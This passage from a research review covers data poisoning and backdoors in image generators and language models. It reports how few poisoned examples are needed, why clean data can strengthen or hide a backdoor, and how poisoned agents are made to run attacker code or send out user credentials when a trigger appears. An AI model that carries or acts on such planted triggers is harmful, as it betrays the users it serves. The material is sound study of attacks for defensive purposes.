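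If majority voting decided the outcome, both attacks would have failed, because well under half of the pictures were poisoned. They succeeded partly because of how success was defined. An attack counted as successful whenever the classifier found that the generated picture did not show the requested concept, which happened less than 8% of the time with clean models. Stopping a model from generating a recognizable dog is easier than making it generate a cat instead, although the published examples at 1,000 poisoned pictures do show the attacker's concept.

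Honest data still gave some protection. On 15 objects of varying rarity, the attack worked better on the rarer ones. Its success correlated strongly with the number of pictures related in meaning to the target, but only weakly with the number whose captions contained the exact word. This supports the earlier point that a concept's neighbours help protect it.

### The 2% rule

The optimised attack, Nightshade, needed far fewer pictures. Across the model trained from scratch and three existing models, about 50 poisoned pictures gave a success rate of 70–80%, and 200 gave more than 84%. Even generated pictures that still showed the right concept were often unusable, such as dogs with six legs. With 25 poisoned pictures in the training data, people judged only 40% of these generated pictures usable.

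To find out how honest data affects the attack, Shan and colleagues added more honest pictures of the target and its related concepts to the training set of the model they trained from scratch. They then found the number of poisoned pictures needed for a success rate above 90%. This number rose linearly with the honest data, and averaged about 2% of it:

m ≈ 0.02 × h

One poisoned picture thus offset about 50 honest ones. At that ratio, a concept with 2,260 honest pictures would need about 45 poisoned ones, but the paper reports only 70–80% success with 50, so some concepts must need more than the average suggests.

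This linear growth protects common concepts. In the LAION-Aesthetic collection, about 72,000 pictures are related to "alien" and almost 20 million to "portrait". If the rule held at that scale, an attacker would need about 1,400 poisoned pictures for "alien" and nearly 400,000 for "portrait". These estimates are extrapolated from one small model, so they are more useful for comparing the two concepts than for predicting how many pictures either would take.

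### Why one poisoned picture can offset fifty honest ones

Honest pictures of a concept vary widely. Photographs captioned "dog" differ in breed, pose, background and lighting, and many captions also mention other things. Each picture changes the model's parameters in a somewhat different direction, so much of the changes' effect cancels out when training adds them together. Shan and colleagues designed their poison to avoid this. They chose captions that focused on the target concept and aimed all the pictures at a single replacement concept, using typical AI-generated examples of it.

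A simple sum shows how this leads to a linear rule. Suppose an honest picture moves the model by an average of a towards the right association, after cancellation, and a poisoned picture moves it by b towards the wrong one. The attack succeeds roughly when

m × b > h × a, or m/h > a/b

If the two kinds of picture are equally effective, a/b is 1 and the attacker needs a majority. If an honest picture is one-fiftieth as effective as a poisoned one, 2% is enough. Each side of the inequality is proportional to its number of pictures, so doubling the honest data doubles the poison needed, whatever the ratio.

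The final Nightshade pictures are real photographs of the target concept, altered so slightly that people see nothing wrong, although the network represents them internally much as it represents the replacement concept. This disguise does not explain the attack's strength, because an attack adapted from Glaze, an earlier tool that also shifts a picture's internal representation, needed 800 pictures to succeed, about as many as crude mislabelling. The obvious remaining explanation is that the poisoned pictures are consistent with each other, but the redesign changed several things at once, and the researchers did not test each change separately.

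Jang and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They report that attacks of this type work when all the poisoned data is built around one fixed target picture. When they used varied pictures of the replacement concept, such as different cats, the honest data outweighed the poison, and the attack either failed or badly degraded the images. This supports the idea that agreement matters, although the evidence is example pictures, without success rates.

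They also offer it as a criticism of Nightshade. They say a model poisoned with a fixed target reproduces that one picture whatever the prompt, so a request for a dog playing in a pool yields the same cat, with no pool. But Shan and colleagues say they generate a separate picture of the replacement concept for each poisoned example. They also show a doubly poisoned model drawing a cat in an impressionist style, which a model that had memorised a single picture could not easily do. Shan and colleagues' success rates don't settle the dispute, because the classifier counts any picture without a dog as a success. The difference matters to an attacker who wants a convincing substitute, but not to one who only wants to spoil a concept.

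### Why a million earlier pictures gave so little protection

The results for the three existing models seem at first to contradict the 2% rule. These models had already trained on an average of 986,000 pictures related to each target concept when Shan and colleagues updated them with new pictures, some of them poisoned. With crude mislabelling, the weaker attack, 750 poisoned pictures gave a success rate of 85%, and 1,000 gave more than 90%, even though 1,000 is only about 0.1% of 986,000.

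The explanation is that the model trains only on the pictures in the update. The earlier pictures shaped its parameters, but they no longer produce changes that counteract the poison. Only the honest pictures in the update do that, and few of them showed the target concept. The update consisted of 100,000 randomly chosen pictures (an appendix to the paper gives 50,000). If the concept was as common there as in a collection of 600 million with 986,000 related pictures, the update contained about 160 honest pictures of it. The attacker's local share would then be about 82% with 750 poisoned pictures and about 86% with 1,000.

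The earlier training helped somewhat, because a model that has already learned a concept well must change more before it loses that concept. On these estimates, the crude attack needed four to six poisoned pictures for each honest one in the update to an existing model, but fewer than one for every two honest ones when the model was trained from scratch. In the examples from SDXL, 500 poisoned pictures had only a weak effect.

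The same reasoning explains why the damage lasts. The researchers poisoned one model with 500 pictures and then continued training it on 200,000 clean ones, and the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. At the rate assumed above, those 200,000 would include only about 330 pictures of the target concept. A topic that is common in a model's original training data can still be rare in a later update, so judging how exposed the topic is means counting the honest examples in that update.

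### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Related concepts share both honest data and poison. Shan and colleagues poisoned single concepts in SDXL and tested about 2,000 others, sorted by their distance from the poisoned concept in the text encoder. When they counted related pictures, they treated two concepts as related if the distance between them was below 4.8.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | Success with 100 poisoned pictures | Success with 300 |
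|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the target itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

A hundred pictures therefore damaged about 18 neighbours almost as badly as the target, so a user cannot avoid the attack by asking for a "husky" instead of a "dog". Beyond a distance of 9, the rate was no higher than the error rate of clean models.

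Poison also spread between concepts that the text encoder represents as far apart but that often occur together. After an attack on "fantasy art", the model failed on requests for paintings by Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy artist, but could still imitate Van Gogh. In a larger test with 195 artists, poisoning an art style with 200 pictures spoiled at least 91% of the outputs for prompts that named only an artist of that style. An attack on a topic with little training data can therefore damage related topics that have more, although the effect is weaker on less closely related topics.

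### Harm spread over everything

Ruining a whole model takes many more poisoned pictures. Shan and colleagues poisoned randomly chosen concepts in SDXL with 100 pictures each. At 250 concepts, its images scored worse on standard measures than those of a generator from 2017, even for prompts that no attack had targeted. At 500 concepts, the output was close to random noise. The 250-concept attack used 25,000 poisoned pictures, or 20% of an update that also contained 100,000 honest ones, which matches the old estimate for general degradation. For the model trained from scratch, similar damage took 500 concepts and 50,000 pictures, nearly 5% of the training set.

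A theory published in September 2026 examines how such general damage grows with the poison rate. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured the damage by perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts text. For a poison rate ε, counted in tokens, they define

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model) / (perplexity of a matching clean model) − 1

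with both models tested on clean text. If training is mathematically smooth, Δ should be proportional to ε². The derivation starts from the training loss, a weighted average of the clean and poisoned losses:

L(θ) = (1 − ε) × L_clean(θ) + ε × L_poison(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. For small ε, poisoning moves the best θ away from the clean optimum by a distance proportional to ε, just as it moved the mean earlier. The clean loss has zero slope at the clean optimum, so moving a small distance d from it raises the loss in proportion to d². The damage is therefore proportional to ε², and cutting the poison rate to a tenth cuts the damage to a hundredth.

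Real training runs did not follow this rule. Halder and colleagues trained language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text into which they had inserted either gibberish or passages that switched from English to French. The damage fitted a power law, Δ ≈ C × εᵃ, with an exponent a that was not a whole number. The exponent changed during training and, at the end of the training budget, was higher for larger models. If the exponent is below 2, damage falls more slowly than the smooth theory predicts as the poison becomes rarer. At an exponent of 1.5, for example, a tenth of the poison would do about a thirty-second of the damage.

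To explain how such exponents can arise, they analysed a simplified learner that estimates many separate quantities. Each training example bears on only one quantity, chosen at random, and a few honest examples are extremely large. The learner caps how much any single example can count. A high cap keeps more of the information in the rare, large honest examples, but also gives each poisoned example more influence. A low cap does the reverse. Calling the cap τ, the poison adds damage in one of two ways:

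- With few honest examples per quantity, one poisoned example is enough to cause an error of order τ on the quantity it hits. The share of quantities hit is proportional to ε, so the average squared error is of order ετ².
- With many honest examples per quantity, every quantity also receives some poison, but the honest examples dilute it to an error of order ετ. The squared error is of order (ετ)².

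The best cap balances this damage against the honest information lost. Let q describe how quickly very large honest examples become rare, with a small q meaning that they are relatively common. At the best cap, the damage is proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)) when honest examples are few and to ε^(2−2/q) when they are plentiful. For q = 2 the exponents are 0.5 and 1, and simulations confirmed both. A hundredfold cut in the poison rate then reduces the damage tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. (The order reverses if q is below about 1.24, when extreme examples are very common.)

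This is the protection that plentiful data gives, in a setting simple enough to solve exactly. The setting corresponds less closely to language models. Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts like the cap, because it leaves some directions in the parameters only partly learned, but their argument depends on assumptions they have not established. They also used higher poison rates than most studies of targeted attacks, and say that very low rates need further experiments.

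The power law describes overall quality, so it does not give the success rate of an attack concentrated on one topic. Suppose an attacker ruins a model's answers on a topic that makes up one millionth of the test text, raising perplexity there by a factor of about 150. Overall perplexity would rise by only about 0.0005%. An attacker can therefore control what a model does on a rare topic while causing almost no general damage, and a steep power law is not evidence to the contrary.

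The simplified learner is more useful for understanding a single quantity, where the effect of a poisoned example depends on how many honest examples accompany it. In the theory, poison falls on the quantities at random, so when honest examples are few and poison is rare, most quantities receive no poison. An attacker who can choose the target would presumably put all the poison where honest examples are fewest, but the theory does not cover that case.

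## Triggers, where there is no honest data to outvote

Honest examples protect a topic only if they fall in the same region as the poison, and a trigger lets the attacker create a region that has none. However much honest text a developer adds, h stays at zero if none of that text contains the trigger. In Shan and colleagues' attacks on ordinary concepts, by contrast, the amount of poison needed grew in proportion to the number of honest pictures.

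That leaves open whether more data weakens a backdoor in practice. Training on each document adjusts the same parameters, so billions of tokens of unrelated text might gradually overwrite what the model learned from a few poisoned documents. Manoj and Blum's proof to the contrary assumes an idealised learner, and a large language model may not resemble one.

### The same 250 documents from 600 million to 13 billion parameters

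In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions, and ran each of the 24 resulting combinations three times with different random seeds.

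The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. This goal is crude, but the researchers could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Random text has a high perplexity because its tokens are hard to predict. The researchers counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, which meant the text was noticeably degraded.

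With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, it succeeded at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the set for the largest. The attack was no weaker on the largest model, even though the poison rate was about 22 times lower.

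The backdoor's effect was also similar across model sizes at the same stage of training, most consistently in the runs with 500 poisoned documents. Halfway through those runs, every model had trained on about 250 poisoned documents, but the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Model size and clean data rose together in this comparison. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could have hidden some dilution of the poison by the extra clean text. The runs on half and double the usual data help separate the two factors, at least for the smaller models, where a fourfold difference in clean text at a fixed model size had little effect on the attack.

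"Near-constant", the term in the paper's title, is about as precise as the evidence allows. At each model size, the required number of poisoned documents lay between 100 and 250, and the researchers tested nothing in between, so they could have missed a moderate rise with scale. Their largest model is also far smaller than today's largest. The 11-trillion-token training run in NIST's example would use about 42 times as much text as their biggest run.

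### What changes the number, and what later training undoes

In experiments that used less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through its original run. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of the rate.

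The density of the poison mattered somewhat. When half of a training batch was poisoned instead of a tenth, the model needed more poisoned examples in total. The researchers suggest that learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates, so crowding many poisoned examples into one update wastes some of them. Spacing the poisoned batches further apart made little difference. If an attacker's documents land at random in a huge dataset, they are already spread across many updates, so few are wasted.

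The amount of clean text that Pythia had already trained on didn't matter either. The researchers took copies saved after about a quarter, a half and nearly all of the original training, and trained each on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. They used the same learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) for all three. Each copy learned the backdoor within four batches, which held about 4,100 examples, far more than 250. That fits the idea that crowding poisoned examples into a batch wastes some of them, although the behaviour and the learning rate also differed from the main runs.

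Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, gave the same pattern. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned ones needed. They fitted a formula to these results, with n for the size of the dataset and m for the number of poisoned examples:

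success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^m)

For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same range, so the curve can't be used to predict results for much larger datasets.

They also planted the German backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Raising it 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

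Training on clean data after the poison did weaken the backdoor. With Pythia, the attack's success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining, and how fast it fell depended on how the researchers had arranged the earlier poison. With Llama, training on all the poison first and then on 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate down to nearly zero. In the 72 main runs, the researchers spread the poison throughout training, so no model ended with a long stretch of clean data.

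Training that opposed the planted behaviour worked faster. The researchers took models with the German backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. These examples didn't contain the trigger, so defenders can sometimes weaken a backdoor without knowing what activates it, if they have guessed what it does.

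### The number depends on the behaviour

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately for a more complicated backdoor. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model as an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. Once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year, the backdoor made the agent also run a command that sent the user's credentials to the attacker. Across 161 training runs, they used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and they considered the backdoor installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests.

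The trigger never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when poison made up nearly half of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples and showed no steady trend with the poisoned share. These runs are weaker evidence that the required number is constant than the Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold rather than a hundredfold. Chance also played a large part near the threshold. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost identical training losses but success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

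For a given behaviour and training method, the number of poisoned examples needed therefore stays roughly the same as the dataset grows. It varies widely between behaviours, from a few dozen to several hundred in these experiments alone.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a theoretical account that partly explains why such low poison rates can work. It analyses a classifier simple enough to solve exactly, which separates two overlapping clouds of points. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points a distance s in the trigger's direction, and gives them the wrong label. If s is small, the trigger falls within the natural variation of the honest data, so the honest examples do constrain what the model can learn about it.

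A linear classifier can respond to the trigger only by tilting its boundary, and the attack works when π × s² is large enough, where π is the poison rate and s is the trigger's strength. A model that learns new features can build a detector for the trigger itself, and the attack then works when π × s⁴ is large enough. If the attacker cuts π to a hundredth, the trigger must be ten times as strong for the linear classifier but only about 3.2 times as strong for the feature-learning model. In experiments on small image collections, a weaker trigger was also enough for networks that learned features, at every poison rate. However, the theory doesn't predict that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough at every scale, because even the feature-learning model requires a stronger trigger as the poison rate falls, whereas Souly and colleagues used the same kind of trigger at every scale.

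### A backdoor that survives post-training

The 72 models were not trained beyond pretraining, and their backdoor only produced bad text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether poisoning only the pretraining data could make a finished agent take a harmful action.

They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. Judging by document lengths in their smaller runs, the poison amounted to roughly 500,000 short documents. They then post-trained each model on clean data in three stages, using example answers, human preferences between competing answers, and rewards for solving command-line tasks that software could check. The poison was meant to teach the models to download and run a program from the attacker's address, which would let the attacker run any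 code on the user's machine.

The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in that company's own requests without the attacker doing anything. The second kind has the advantages of both kinds of thin region, because there are probably few honest examples to counteract the poison, and the victims supply the trigger themselves.

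The researchers gave each model about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger and drew 32 answers to each. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one answer contained the harmful command, because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-attempt rate, the share of all answers that contain the command, is closer to the risk in any one request. The table shows both rates after all post-training, averaged over three runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets.

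| Model | Ordinary trigger, 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, one attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

The two measures together show that the successes were concentrated on a minority of prompts. In one run of the largest model with the rare string, 4.0% of single attempts succeeded. If every prompt had carried that same risk, at least one of 32 attempts would have succeeded on about 73% of prompts, but the actual figure was 20%.

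Without the trigger, the poisoned agents never produced the harmful command on a standard set of command-line tasks, and produced it in at most 0.06% of answers to the rare-string tasks. Their scores on ordinary benchmarks matched those of unpoisoned models. The ordinary trigger worked equally well on file paths that appeared in none of the poisoned documents, so the region was the whole family of paths containing that name.

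Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, the 32-attempt rate was 30.2% after pretraining, though it ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% between runs. It rose to 92.0% after the first post-training stage and then barely changed. Hu and colleagues attribute the low early figure to the test's format, since a model that has only been pretrained hasn't yet learned the layout of an agent's conversations. The backdoor may have survived because this post-training taught general skills and safe answers, whereas the training that nearly erased the German backdoor in Pythia taught the opposite of the planted behaviour.

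The content of the poison also made a large difference. The table reports the stronger of two designs. With the weaker design, the ordinary trigger reached only 3.2% on the largest model at the same poison rate.

All three models were trained on the same amounts of clean and poisoned text, so only their size can explain the rise from 13.1% to 92.7%. Vulnerability doesn't always grow with size. The poison in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* had no trigger and made models favour one named entity over another. Post-training removed more of this effect from larger models. About 40% remained at 65 million parameters, and under 15% at 709 million and 1.3 billion.

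### Does the agentic backdoor need a constant number?

Earlier work had assumed a poison rate of 0.1%, which is hundreds of times more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues needed. Hu and colleagues also tried far smaller amounts. In these runs the three models trained on about 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens, roughly in proportion to their size. Each figure is a 32-attempt success rate from a single run, measured after all post-training. A dash marks a combination the researchers didn't report.

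| Poisoned documents | Trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Rare string | 0% | 0% | – |
| 250 | Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,500 | Rare string | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| 2,500 | Ordinary | 0% | 0% | – |
| 50,000 | Rare string | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

This backdoor needs more than 250 documents. The 1.4% reached with 2,500 documents on the largest model corresponds to 0.07% of single attempts. The rate on the same tasks without the trigger was zero, so the trigger made a difference, but the attack nearly failed.

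The three results for 50,000 poisoned documents are 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, with no consistent trend as the models and datasets grow. They should be similar if the number of poisoned documents alone determined the outcome. But the 20.8% is higher than any of the same model's three runs with the full 0.1% of poison, so much of this scatter is probably chance. The results don't refute the idea that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough, but they offer no real support for it either. For the ordinary trigger on the largest model, the researchers tested nothing between 250 documents, which had no effect, and roughly 500,000, which succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, so the threshold could be anywhere in between.

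Both studies planted backdoors with a fixed response, gibberish in one and a single command in the other. No one has yet tested at this scale whether a backdoor could adapt its actions to the situation, for instance by inserting a different flaw into each program an agent edits.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

So far, clean data outside the trigger's region has at worst failed to help the defender. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) found cases in which it helped the attacker. The title refers to the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

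Their main experiment builds on an effect called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists, which contained only numbers, were the poison. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on Michael's requests and these lists, leaving out the instruction about German, and asked it everyday questions.

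The model never answered in German when it was trained on the poison alone. The researchers then added to the training data 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users, with no instruction about language. After this training, the model answered 72.0% of questions from Michael in German, and none of the questions from anyone else in German.

A longer training run can't explain the change. When the researchers trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as they had used for the mixture, the rate stayed at 0%. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones never raised it above 4.0%. In a training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was 0% with no poison, 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and 0% again when all of them were. A repeat showed the same rise and fall but gave 36.7% at the 30% mixture, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

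The effect also occurred without subliminal learning. Some models fine-tuned on obsolete bird names begin to write like a 19th-century person. With 600 such examples linked to Michael, Qwen3-8B wrote this way in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names, linked to other users, raised this to 71.9%. A language model scored these answers, and the researchers found its scoring lenient. In a third experiment, the poison consisted of examples in which the model gamed the criteria of small tasks because its instructions asked it to. Adding normal answers under normal instructions raised the share of harmful or hostile answers under the gaming instructions from 6.7% to 15.7%.

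### A regression that explains the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of credit assignment. In every poisoned list, either the task of continuing numbers or the name Michael could account for the trait. If all the training data are poisoned, the two always occur together, so the data can't show which is responsible. The model then associates the trait with whichever is easier to use. The task fills the whole prompt and is a much stronger signal than one name, so the model associates the trait almost entirely with the task. Everyday questions don't involve continuing numbers, so the German never appears.

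They express the idea as a ridge regression, a standard method that fits the data while keeping its coefficients small. Let x be the part of the trait that the model credits to the task and z the part that it credits to the trigger, where 1 is the full trait. With m poisoned examples and k clean ones, training minimises

m(1 − x − z)² + (a + qk)x² + cz²

The first term pushes x + z towards 1, because every poisoned example shows the full trait with both features present. The constants a and c are the cost of crediting the task and the trigger, and a is much smaller than c because the task is the stronger signal. Each clean example shows the task without the trait, which adds to the cost of crediting the task. The number q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same kind of request. The solution for z, which Clarke and colleagues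 call L, is

L = 1 / (1 + c/m + c/(a + qk))

For illustration, they set a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, c/m is 0.3 and c/a is 30, so L is 1/31.3, or about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76%.

| Poisoned, m | Clean, k | Similarity, q | Share credited to the trigger, L |
|---|---|---|---|
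| 5,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 400 | 100,000 | 1 | 21% |

These percentages measure the strength of the trait that the model attaches to the trigger, so they aren't directly comparable to the share of answers in German. The 76% is close to the measured 72.0% only by coincidence, because of the constants chosen. The formula does reproduce the pattern: more poison barely helps without clean data, unrelated clean data does nothing, and too little poison has a weak effect however much clean data surrounds it.

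Measurements inside the network are consistent with this explanation. The researchers found the direction in which the model's internal numbers move when it is told to answer in German. Training only on poison shifted those numbers slightly in that direction for every user, and somewhat more for Michael. Training on the mixture shifted them about six times as far for Michael as training only on poison did, and hardly at all for other users.

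### The conditions, and where they fail

Three conditions had to hold in the German experiment, the first of which was a trigger. When the researchers removed the names from all the examples, the rate fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had exceeded 90%.

The backdoor also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 gave 18.0%, and 1,500 gave 70.0%. The minimum seemed to depend on having about one poisoned example in each batch, which the regression doesn't cover. With 500 poisoned lists, raising the number of clean ones from 50,000 to 200,000 nearly eliminated the backdoor, so too much dilution can defeat the attack. This limit can't apply to every backdoor, because the attack still worked in the largest run by Souly and colleagues, where about a billion tokens separated one poisoned document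 from the next.

Finally, the clean data had to resemble the poison. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers brought the rate to 0%, while replacing half of them only weakened the effect. The requirement was looser in the experiment on gaming the criteria, where one general instruction dataset still raised the rate of harmful answers from 6.7% to 9.7%.

Clean data isn't always necessary for a model to learn a backdoor. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller open model from Google, began to learn the German backdoor from poison alone at about 50,000 examples, and learned it every time at 200,000. The regression can't account for this, because its L stays near 3% however much poison there is. The training algorithm also mattered, and the German backdoor never appeared with plain gradient descent. All the evidence comes from fine-tuning two small language models and from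 a small classifier of handwritten digits, so nobody yet knows whether the effect occurs in pretraining.

### Clean data inside and outside the region

The regression of Clarke and colleagues has no honest examples that contain the trigger, but it is easy to add some. Suppose that h honest lists also come from users named Michael and don't carry the trait. They add a term h(x + z)² to the sum, and the solution becomes

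L = m/(m + h) × 1 / (1 + c/(m + h) + c/(a + qk))

The first factor is the local share. With 5,000 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean lists from other users, 5,000 honest lists from Michael would cut L from 76% to 43%, and 20,000 would cut it to 19%. Clean examples from other users raise L, because they affect it only by increasing k. So a clean example can weaken the backdoor if it contains the trigger and strengthen it if it doesn't.

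Clean data also helped the attacker in the agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor fired on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, only 7 of 27 did, and the others would have been easier to catch. In these models, the clean data did not prevent the backdoor but trained them to keep it hidden when the trigger was absent.

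Clarke and colleagues saw the same narrowing with poison that was strong enough to work alone. After training on 1,500 examples of reckless financial advice with no trigger, a model gave harmful or hostile answers to 19% to 25% of unrelated questions. In other runs, they attached a meaningless tag to 6,000 such examples and added 30,000 ordinary ones. The rate was 39% to 44% with the tag and at most 3.6% without it, below the original model's 4.8%.

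A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data alone may therefore find it harmless, then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with good data of the same kind. To counter the backdoor reliably, the developer would need honest examples that contain the trigger, and can't choose them without knowing what the trigger is.

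## False claims about little-documented subjects

An attacker who wants a model to repeat a false claim doesn't need a trigger, because ordinary users bring out the claim by asking about the subject. But the attacker has to compete with any honest text on the subject and repeat the claim often enough for the model to learn it.

A chatbot can also repeat a claim it has just found through a web search. Journalists often call this data poisoning too, but the search doesn't change the model, and the chatbot stops repeating the claim once the search no longer returns the page containing it. A claim learned in training is stored in the model's parameters, so it remains after the original text is removed.

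### Vaccine misinformation in the training text

In 2025 Alber and colleagues at New York University published an experiment in *Nature Medicine* in which they replaced part of the Pile, a large open collection of text for training language models, with AI-written medical misinformation. In one test they replaced 1 million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with false articles about vaccines, and the model trained on the result produced 4.8% more harmful content, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. ChatGPT wrote the 2,000 articles for $5, according to Kowatek's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*, a repost of a news story.

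The researchers also estimated that the same attack on a larger model, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100, according to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, also a repost. These estimates assume the poison rate stays at 0.001%, so twenty times as much training text takes twenty times as many articles. That assumption is sensible for vaccines, since a larger crawl also brings in more honest text about them. On a subject with only a handful of sources, the attacker's costs might hardly rise. The estimates cover writing the articles but not getting them into a training set.

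Vaccines are well documented. The 60 medical topics in the study averaged more than 200,000 mentions each, so the 2,000 articles were probably a small minority of the text on vaccines. The effect was also small. Over 7% of the model's answers were harmful at a poison rate of 0.001%, and over 10% were harmful at 0.01%.

The poison's share of the 7% depends on whether the 4.8% rise is relative or in percentage points. If it is relative, the clean model already gave harmful answers nearly 7% of the time, and the poison added about a third of a percentage point. If it is in percentage points, the clean rate was a little over 2%, and the poison caused most of the harmful answers. On either reading, a small amount of false text can slightly shift a model's answers on a well-documented subject. The change did not show up on the standard medical benchmarks, according to NYU Langone, the university's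 medical centre.

### Overwriting facts during an update

Developers often continue a model's pretraining on newer text to keep it up to date. A subject that was common in the original training data can be rare in such an update, as Shan and colleagues' attacks on existing image generators showed. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested how much false text an update must contain to overwrite facts that a language model has already learned.

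The researchers used four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They chose 52 facts and paired each with a plausible falsehood. For example, they paired the fact that the cheetah is the fastest animal with the false claim that the tiger is. They wrote both versions many times in the style of social media posts, encyclopedia entries, news stories, forum posts and academic papers. The update contained nothing else, so the share of false statements was both the poison rate and the local share.

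When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer to 5% to 9% of questions. When 50% were false, the rate was 27% to 33%. At 90% and 100%, it was above 55% for every model and reached about 64% in the largest. The paper's abstract gives the 55% figure for a range starting at 50% false statements, which doesn't match the detailed results. The share of unclear answers mostly stayed between 25% and 35%, so the falsehoods replaced correct answers more than they made the models unsure.

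Leaving out unclear answers, the models' share of false answers was roughly the same as the share of false text in their training data. A learner that followed the majority would have kept almost every fact when 10% of the text was false and lost almost every one at 90%. Individual facts tended to flip suddenly, though, after long stretches of training with no visible change. When the training text contained only false statements, the first shift came after about 1,000 steps, or between 100,000 and a million tokens, depending on how much of each batch was padding.

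Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, but this doesn't rule out that subjects with little honest text are the most exposed. Poisoned text made up the same share of the text about every fact in this update, which included none of the honest text from the models' original training. A real update would include more honest text about common facts, and the experiment doesn't test how much that would help.

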